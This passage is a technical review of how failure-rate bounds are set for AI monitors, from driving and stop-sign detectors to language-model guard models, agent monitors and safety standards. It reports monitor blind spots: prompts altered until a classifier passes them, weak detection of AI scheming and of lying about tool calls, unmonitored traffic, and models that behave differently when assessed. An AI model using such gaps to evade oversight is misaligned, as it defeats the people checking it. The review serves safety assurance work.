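*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples a prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The proof assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in question. Rogan-Gladen, however, lets a developer reuse old measurements of sensitivity and specificity for a new model, provided that neither has changed. That assumption is risky, because in the driving simulations described earlier, the same monitor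 prevented a smaller share of crashes after the controller had more training.

### After an alarm

An alarm from a valid test is strong evidence that the failure rate has exceeded its limit. The safety argument can no longer rely on the bound, and the developer has to decide what to do with the system:

- **Withdraw the claim.** If the cause is unknown, the developer has no basis for continued use at the claimed failure rate, so the system has to stop or hand over to its fallback.
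- **Restrict the scope.** If the failures all happened in heavy rain, the system might continue in dry weather. But a developer who excludes the worst conditions after seeing the results will tend to underestimate the failure rate in the rest. The narrower claim needs new data, or separate bounds that already covered each condition.
- **Recalibrate.** The developer can use recent labelled cases to set a more cautious threshold. In Timans and colleagues' method, the thresholds that have not yet raised an alarm are the natural candidates. If none are left, the model itself needs an update.

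Changing the threshold or the model creates a different system, so the joint count of failures and misses restarts at zero and the running value restarts at 1.

### When there is no alarm

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm, because the test limits false alarms but not missed ones. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands and the true rate is twice that, the running value takes about 7,700 labelled demands on average to reach 20, even with the best possible stake. If the true rate is ten times the limit, it takes about 210. For a limit of one in a million, both figures are about a thousand times higher. All of these figures assume that someone labels every demand correctly.

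To get positive evidence that the rate is below its limit, the developer has to reverse the bet and multiply the value by 1 + λ(ε − z), so that the value grows with each success. For a limit of one in 1,000 and the largest permitted stake, the value reaches 20 after 2,995 demands without a failure, the same number that the binomial formula gives. But at that stake, a single failure permanently reduces the value to zero. With a stake about half as large, the value reaches 20 after 5,993 demands if there are no failures, or after about 7,400 if there is one.

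Timans and colleagues note that a conclusion from the reversed bet extends to future demands only if conditions stay the same. If conditions shift in an unknown way, their method can detect that the system has exceeded a limit, but it can't guarantee that the system will stay within that limit.

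## What can be claimed for monitors of language models?

Developers can apply the methods in the earlier sections to any score, including one from a classifier that reads a chatbot's conversations. With language models, researchers have so far used these methods mostly to limit false alarms. The few guarantees about misses cover only failures like those the researchers had collected and labelled.

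### Inputs, labels, users and demands

A chatbot's users can type anything, whereas a stop-sign detector has one narrow task. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that, even after extensive testing, some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

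Labels are also harder to settle. People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, much more than about whether a photo contains a stop sign. Many researchers let another model decide, which can let errors into the data unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase harmful prompts for a test set. A manual check showed that about 14–20% of the outputs were refusals, which had gone into the test set labelled as harmful prompts.

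Some users change their requests until a monitor accepts them. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts that an automated search had altered until one safety classifier rated them safe. A second monitor, which checked that classifier's scores for any change in their distribution, failed to detect the arrival of the altered prompts in 38 of 40 runs because most of them scored like harmless ones. Failures that a developer collects before release can't represent attacks that people design later in response to the monitor.

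Finally, a demand could be a token, a reply, a conversation or a whole agent task. If an agent takes a harmful action at one step in 1,000, up to half of its 500-step tasks could include a harmful action. As with a robot's run, the whole conversation or task is usually the better unit for a safety argument, because steps within it are rarely independent.

### Limiting false alarms

Schirmer and colleagues use the whole answer or conversation as the unit, even though their monitor checks it piece by piece. A harmless conversation counts as a false alarm if the score drops below the threshold at any point. They tested the monitor on three tasks:

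| Task | What the monitor checks | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | Each step of the solution | A model trained to judge reasoning steps |
| Replies to single prompts (FineHarm) | Each token | A small model trained on FineHarm's own training data |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm (Anthropic Red Teaming) | Each turn | Llama Guard |

They set thresholds with conformal risk control, which limits the average false alarm rate, and with a stricter rule that limits the rate with high probability. For comparison, they included two versions of e-valuator, a method that estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad sequence than in a good one and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough.

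False alarms stayed within their targets in almost every setting. The exception was the "anytime" version of e-valuator, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on mathematics problems answered by the model Mistral-7B. It probably exceeded them because its guarantee requires the exact ratio, which the method has to estimate from calibration data.

Detection depended mainly on the quality of the score. On FineHarm, the best monitors caught nearly all harmful replies. On the red-teaming conversations, where the score came from Llama Guard, detection stayed below 80%. For the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that takes almost no extra computation, based on the probability Mistral assigned to the least likely token in each step. At a false alarm target of about 30%, monitors using this score caught around half of the wrong answers, compared with more than 90% for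 monitors using the external model's score.

The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier than e-valuator. On mathematics problems, they flagged wrong answers about halfway through on average. An early alarm limits how much harmful text a user sees, but a guarantee about the whole sequence doesn't require an early alarm.

### Limiting misses

The guarantee that matters for safety is a limit on the miss rate, which Schirmer and colleagues cover in an appendix. A false alarm guarantee doesn't limit harm, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false alarm target while missing every failure.

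They used the same two rules but calibrated the threshold on labelled failures. The miss rate stayed within its target on the mathematics problems, the only task they tested this on. But at low miss targets, the monitor flagged many correct answers. It did so more often for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, than for Mistral, which solves 26%.

Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct answers. But the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that get flagged, so having more correct answers wouldn't directly raise it. A more likely reason is that a better model produces fewer wrong answers for calibration, which forces a more cautious threshold. Its mistakes may also be harder to recognise.

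A developer still has to combine the miss rate with the model's failure rate. The red-teaming data can't supply the failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause harm.

### Failures unlike the training data

A miss rate measured on familiar failures may greatly understate the miss rate on new ones. This is hard to test with commercial guard models (classifiers trained to recognise unsafe conversations) because their training data may already include any failure a researcher thinks of.

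Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, contains 85,164 training conversations, sorted into safe and unsafe with help from a judge model, and seven test sets of failures that the researchers excluded from training. In one test set, the assistant pretends that a failed function call succeeded. To check for leaks, the researchers had a model search samples of the training data for each excluded failure. The model usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

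They then added two novelty scores to the guard model's score: the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. They gave the novelty scores as much weight as possible without reducing detection of familiar harm. The table shows the share of failures flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

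| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 0.7% |
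| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that novelty detection raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar harms, and from 31% to 39% for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. That is a substantial improvement for an addition that takes little compute. In another family of models, a small guard model with novelty detection matched or beat a model about 20 times larger that lacked it.

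Neither score helped much with deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few unusual tokens barely change it. Training on more varied data did not reliably help either. Guard models trained on six of the unfamiliar kinds became better at detecting some versions of the seventh, but most results were close to the combined results of separate models that were each trained on one extra kind.

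Novelty detection also flagged harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor with both novelty scores flagged 97.8% of them. In the version that used only the Mahalanobis distance, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average detection. But a developer can make this correction only after discovering which harmless conversations the monitor flags.

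A developer who tested the guard model on familiar harm would measure a miss rate of 9.2%. If a fifth of the failures in use were lies about missing tools or failed calls, the true miss rate would be about 27%. Collecting more examples of familiar harm would make the 9.2% estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate.

### Thresholds for drifting prompts

The mix of prompts changes as users and topics change, even without a new kind of failure. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared fixed thresholds with ones that adapt after every result. Its proposed method also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. The paper counted a violation whenever an output's risk score exceeded the threshold, and set a target violation rate of 10%.

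In one test, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers arranged the prompts in blocks so that their toxicity changed abruptly. With a fixed threshold, the violation rate just after a change averaged 14.4%. It averaged 9.5% with the new method and about the same with a simpler adaptive method that used a long window of past prompts. Weighting by similarity made little difference in any of the tests. Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run guarantee comes from the adaptive updates and is the same for any weights.

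This guarantee doesn't limit the rate of harmful outputs, because the threshold moves. In the less toxic blocks, one output in ten had to exceed the threshold even though nearly all the text was harmless, so some violations had toxicity scores below 0.1. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the violation rate met its target, but the threshold was so high that the system would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions.

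The method also needs to learn the true risk after every decision. A toxicity classifier supplied it immediately in the experiment, but a deployed chatbot rarely gets such feedback. Low targets also need a long record. For a target δ and a step size γ, the average violation rate over T decisions exceeds the target by at most

(δ + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target of one in 10,000 and a step size of 0.02, it takes just over 10,000 decisions with known outcomes to guarantee that the average is at most twice the target.

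Opoku and Banahene hoped to predict violations without labels by measuring how far each prompt was from earlier ones. The AUROC was 0.51 on the multiple-choice questions, close to chance. It was 0.43 and 0.44 in two toxicity tests, where the prompts farthest from earlier ones led to fewer violations than the rest.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Leong's monitor also works without labels. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier set and raises an alarm if the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between them is too large. Leong tested it on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, using streams that changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs all had false alarms. With the 100-score window, the alarm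 came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

Every prompt after the change came from the new set, which made the shift easy to detect. In a simulation of partial changes, the monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of runs only when about a fifth or more of the traffic changed. It would almost certainly miss a new kind of harmful request that made up one prompt in 1,000.

Harmless traffic can also cause false alarms when it is varied. When Leong used a mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

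After an alarm, the system reweights the calibration cases to correct its conformal threshold. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using the safety classifier's internal features. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt received the same minimum weight, which was no better than leaving them unweighted.

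For Llama Guard on paraphrased harmful prompts, prediction sets contained the right label only 17.5% of the time, against a target of 90%, and reweighting raised this only to 19%. The usual check for extreme weights would not reveal this problem, because the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign.

Reducing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's figure on a set of jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%, though Leong didn't check whether it helped with other shifts. The calibration set contained only harmless prompts and the new prompts were labelled harmful, so the improvement was observed in testing but isn't guaranteed.

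### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, treat a complete agent run as one case and label it by whether, in hindsight, someone should have intervened. Their monitor learns readable rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". It then adds up the evidence with a betting rule. At each step, it multiplies a running value by

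exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise, λ is the stake, and p₀ is a rate at which the rules may apply in runs that need no help. If p₀ is 0.2 and exp(λ) is 4, each step on which a rule applies multiplies the value by 2.5, and each other step multiplies it by 0.625. With an alarm level of 20, four such steps in a row are enough to stop the agent, provided that the monitoring period has begun.

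Chen and colleagues prove limits on unnecessary and missed interventions. Schirmer and colleagues had earlier written that they knew of no language model monitor with a guarantee about misses. The new limits depend on how clearly the learned rules separate failing runs from other runs, and on how much the rules change when a training run is replaced. Past and future runs must also be exchangeable within each of these two groups. The overall share of failing runs can therefore change, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new type of failure.

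In a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the monitor reduced the agent's token use by 34%. The false alarm rate was 13.64%, and what Chen and colleagues call output precision rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. If precision means the share of completed runs that succeed, these percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded and 29 of the 98 that would have failed.

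On that reading, the monitor missed about 70% of failures, though a monitor like this can still save money. With only 22 successful runs, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 32%.

### Activity outside the monitor

A failure rate calculated from monitoring records covers only the monitored activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for internal traffic. The system includes probes that read a model's internal activations, a second model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and human responders. The company also audits current internal traffic. If each layer examines only the cases the previous layer flagged, a failure the first layer misses never reaches the others.

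OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A rate based on those records would not cover less capable models or customer use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for customer use.

A cautious developer has to count unmonitored tasks as failures, as with demands outside the operating scope. If the monitor covers 98% of agents' tasks, the limit on unflagged failures can't be lower than 2%, however good the monitor is. To claim a limit below 2%, the developer has to extend the monitoring or review a random sample of the unmonitored tasks.

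A failure rate or miss rate measured in an assessment also doesn't apply to ordinary use if the model behaves differently while being assessed.

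## What do standards and safety assessors accept?

A failure-rate bound helps a developer only if an assessor accepts it as evidence, and safety standards differ on whether software can have a failure rate.

### Numerical targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level sets a range for the probability of failure per demand if the function acts on demand at most once a year, or for dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously. An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free operation would support each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the list, and the table gives the figures for 95% confidence.

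| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These figures apply the rule of three to the strict end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, so its figures are a tenth as large. Even at the lenient end, showing that a continuous function meets SIL 4 takes about 34,000 years of failure-free operation.

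If each failure of an AI component counts as a demand on its monitor, the monitor's miss rate is its probability of failure on demand. By this measure, the stop-sign monitor falls far short of SIL 1 because it missed 115 of 200 failures. Yang and Wang's driving monitor missed 2 of 31, a rate within the SIL 1 range, but the upper confidence limit on that rate, about 19%, is too high for SIL 1. If the component fails more than once a year, the hourly targets apply instead.

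A program takes on the level of the safety function it helps to carry out. However, Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard recommends development methods rather than requiring developers to show that the program achieves the corresponding failure rate. They believe developers should demonstrate the rate routinely, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to assessors' satisfaction.

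DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects software failure rates. It states that developing software to a particular level does not give it a failure rate, and it offers no guidance on predicting reliability, on the grounds that the available methods could not be trusted.

One reason for this caution is that hardware parts wear out and vary, so engineers can learn from the failures of many similar parts, whereas every copy of a program has the same faults. Another is that nobody can test for long enough to confirm the lowest failure rates. Standards therefore concentrate on how engineers develop and check software. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for examining designs and code are a poor fit for behaviour learned from data.

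### The dispute over software failure rates

Daniels and Tudor argue that most statistical claims about software wrongly assume the same chance of failure on every run. They imagine a program that works 65,535 times and then fails when its counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate at no more than one in about 11,700 hours.

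Their claim that the mathematics requires a test with no failures is less well supported, because the binomial formula and Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule both allow for failures.

Ladkin and Littlewood defend statistical evaluation because nobody can predict which inputs a program will receive, but they allow it only under strict conditions:

- Future inputs have the same distribution as those in the operating record.
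- The record includes every failure and no false ones.
- The output depends only on the current input, not on anything left over from earlier runs.
- No unnoticed factor affects the program.

Assessors apply these conditions literally. Some programs have a maintenance mode in which the normal safety function doesn't work, and a particular input switches it on. Records of ordinary use may not contain that input. If it occurs in the new application, the program will fail, even if every other input is as common as before. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

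Ladkin and Littlewood also consider an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, more than enough for SIL 3 by their figures. They reject the developer's SIL 3 claim because everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and the same sequence will probably never occur again. The condition about earlier runs is easier to meet for a reactor protection program that resets after each demand. All the readings since the last reset then count as one input.

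The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the chance of failure may be constant for a simple interlock with no memory. Their example of a counter violates the condition about earlier runs, and in the leap-year example the record contains no 29 February.

For most other software, they prefer careful development and mathematical proof, which Tudor's company sells tools for. They note that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. This is also an argument from service history, though for a development process rather than a single program. The claim doesn't cover flawed requirements, which contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Proof is harder to use for a pedestrian detector because nobody can write down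 exactly which images show a pedestrian.

An image classifier that handles each image separately and no longer learns meets the condition about earlier runs better than most software does. A monitor with a fixed threshold does too, but one that adapts its threshold carries information from one case to the next. The conditions about inputs and failure records are harder to meet, because streets change and many organisations review only flagged cases.

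### Standards that leave the method open

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) describes a trend towards standards that set high-level objectives and let developers choose how to show they have met them. One example it gives is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

Aviation rules for AI are still being developed. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

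Where a standard doesn't specify a method, the developer has to justify any number taken from a monitor. A measured frequency comes from counting outcomes. A modelled probability comes from a calculation that assumes how causes and effects are related. A degree of belief is how sure someone is that a claim is true.

### Writing down the doubts

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues connect claims to evidence through explicit reasoning and record reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim, such as testing that covered too few conditions. In the stop-sign argument, the possibility of wrong labels is an undercutting defeater for the failure count.

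One template starts with the confidence in a claim, which may come from a statistical test, and adjusts it for remaining doubts. Suppose a test supports a bound with 99.99% confidence, but assessors think there is a 5% chance that the test data do not represent real use. Adding the two chances of error reduces the confidence to just under 95%, and more test cases of the same kind would barely raise it.

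Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic. They expect that in many situations assessors will judge only whether the developer has dealt with each doubt well enough, and will call the resulting confidence "adequate". That judgement is a degree of belief, even when the claim contains a measured failure rate. The chance of error that *Bounding the Black Box* asks regulators to accept covers only sampling error.

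### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates confidence while the system is running. In the paper's simulator, a neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the line.

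A second model, a Bayesian network, estimates the aircraft's true position from the current image, the neural network's estimates and the output of a novelty detector. It also forecasts the position about two seconds ahead. In one example, it gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the line.

This is a modelled probability for a single moment. It doesn't mean that the aircraft strays too far on one taxi run in 20. We could expect the aircraft to be within bounds in 95% of similar moments only if the model were calibrated. Asaadi and colleagues tested how well the model separated safe positions from unsafe ones at a fixed threshold, not whether it was calibrated.

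The threshold was a 30% probability of being more than 2 metres from the line. The researchers and their industrial partners chose it using engineering judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. In one overcast test, the neural network's own estimates identified only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was out of bounds, while the Bayesian network identified 99%. In a clear-weather test, they identified 20% and 80% respectively. These are measured frequencies, so a developer could use the Bayesian network's miss rates of 1% and 20% in a failure-rate calculation for the simulated conditions. The 95% would need a calibration test before it could be used in this way.

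### SafeML in a Bayesian network

Arshadizadeh and colleagues use a Bayesian network for a simulated group of self-driving vehicles that follow a leader and read speed-limit signs. Their novelty detector, SafeML, compares the colours in a new image with those in training images of the sign the classifier predicted. For each of three colour channels, it calculates a p-value, the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the image came from the same population as the training images. This is different from the probability that the classifier misread the sign. By the paper's formula, SafeML flags the image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less.

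The Bayesian network receives only the flag, not the p-value, and combines it with information such as speed and the distance between vehicles. It divides the probability among six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The probability of critical ML failure was 54.08% with a flag and a speed below the predicted limit, compared with about 4% without a flag.

The 54.08% figure appears in six of the cases the researchers list. The classifier misread the sign in five of them and read it correctly in the sixth. The figure depends on probabilities built into the network, and the paper does not explain where they came from. It is therefore a modelled probability, and its two decimal places are not evidence of its accuracy.

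A developer could replace some of these built-in probabilities with measured ones by counting how often the classifier misreads flagged and unflagged signs in representative driving. The experiment can't supply those frequencies because the researchers concentrated on signs that the classifier had misread. They also acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a similar network for automated parking. They use hazard analysis to choose its inputs, such as fog and lighting, and calculate a variance for each estimate. The variance comes from the same model, so it does not account for causes of failure that the engineers left out.

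### From a risk rating to operational risk

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) try to connect a monitor's rating to a system's true risk. CENTRY uses an AI system's inputs and outputs to infer hidden levels of risk from the system's data, hardware and model. It rates each risk and may intervene when a rating exceeds its threshold, for example by disabling an unreliable data source.

The true risk of each part has an acceptable limit, or budget. For any future moment, the central theorem states that

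P(true risk over budget) ≤ η + α,

where η is the chance that the true risk is over budget while the rating is within its threshold, and α is the chance that the rating exceeds its threshold. The proof is short, because whenever the true risk is over budget, the rating is either within its threshold or above it. If the system can always act so that its ratings stay within their thresholds, α is zero and only η remains.

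Banerjee and Raju call η the dangerous-false-negative rate. It is a joint probability, like the rate of unflagged failures, not a miss rate.

The theorem takes η as given, and Banerjee and Raju say that developers must calibrate or bound it empirically. Their example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The rating for data risk is 0.977, and the model forecasts that an intervention will lower it to 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.3. Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers for illustration, and they note that the forecast alone doesn't guarantee anything about the true risk.

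Measuring η is hard because the true risk is hidden. The paper defines risk as expected harm and divides it among data, hardware and model. Incident records don't show whether the data's share has exceeded its budget. Banerjee and Raju suggest degrading the data, restricting the hardware or substituting a weaker model to see whether the ratings change. They also suggest checking the predicted probabilities against audited outcomes where these exist. Popov and Strigini's objection to planted faults also applies to these deliberate changes.

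The theorem also requires the limit on η to hold given everything the system has observed so far. An audit of many past cases gives only an average, and η could average 0.1% but be 10% in the system's current situation.

To cover a whole period, the theorem adds up the limits for all three parts at every step. If the period has 100 steps and the total must not exceed 1%, each limit can be at most about one in 30,000. Showing with 95% confidence that one part meets that limit takes about 90,000 independent audited cases without a dangerous false negative. If the developer treated each whole period as one trial, 299 periods without a dangerous false negative would be enough to limit the average chance of one in a period to 1%, with the same confidence.

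A developer could make η measurable by replacing the hidden risk with an event that reviewers can recognise, such as a harmful answer. η would then be the rate of harmful answers that the rating did not flag, and measuring it would again require reviewing unflagged cases.
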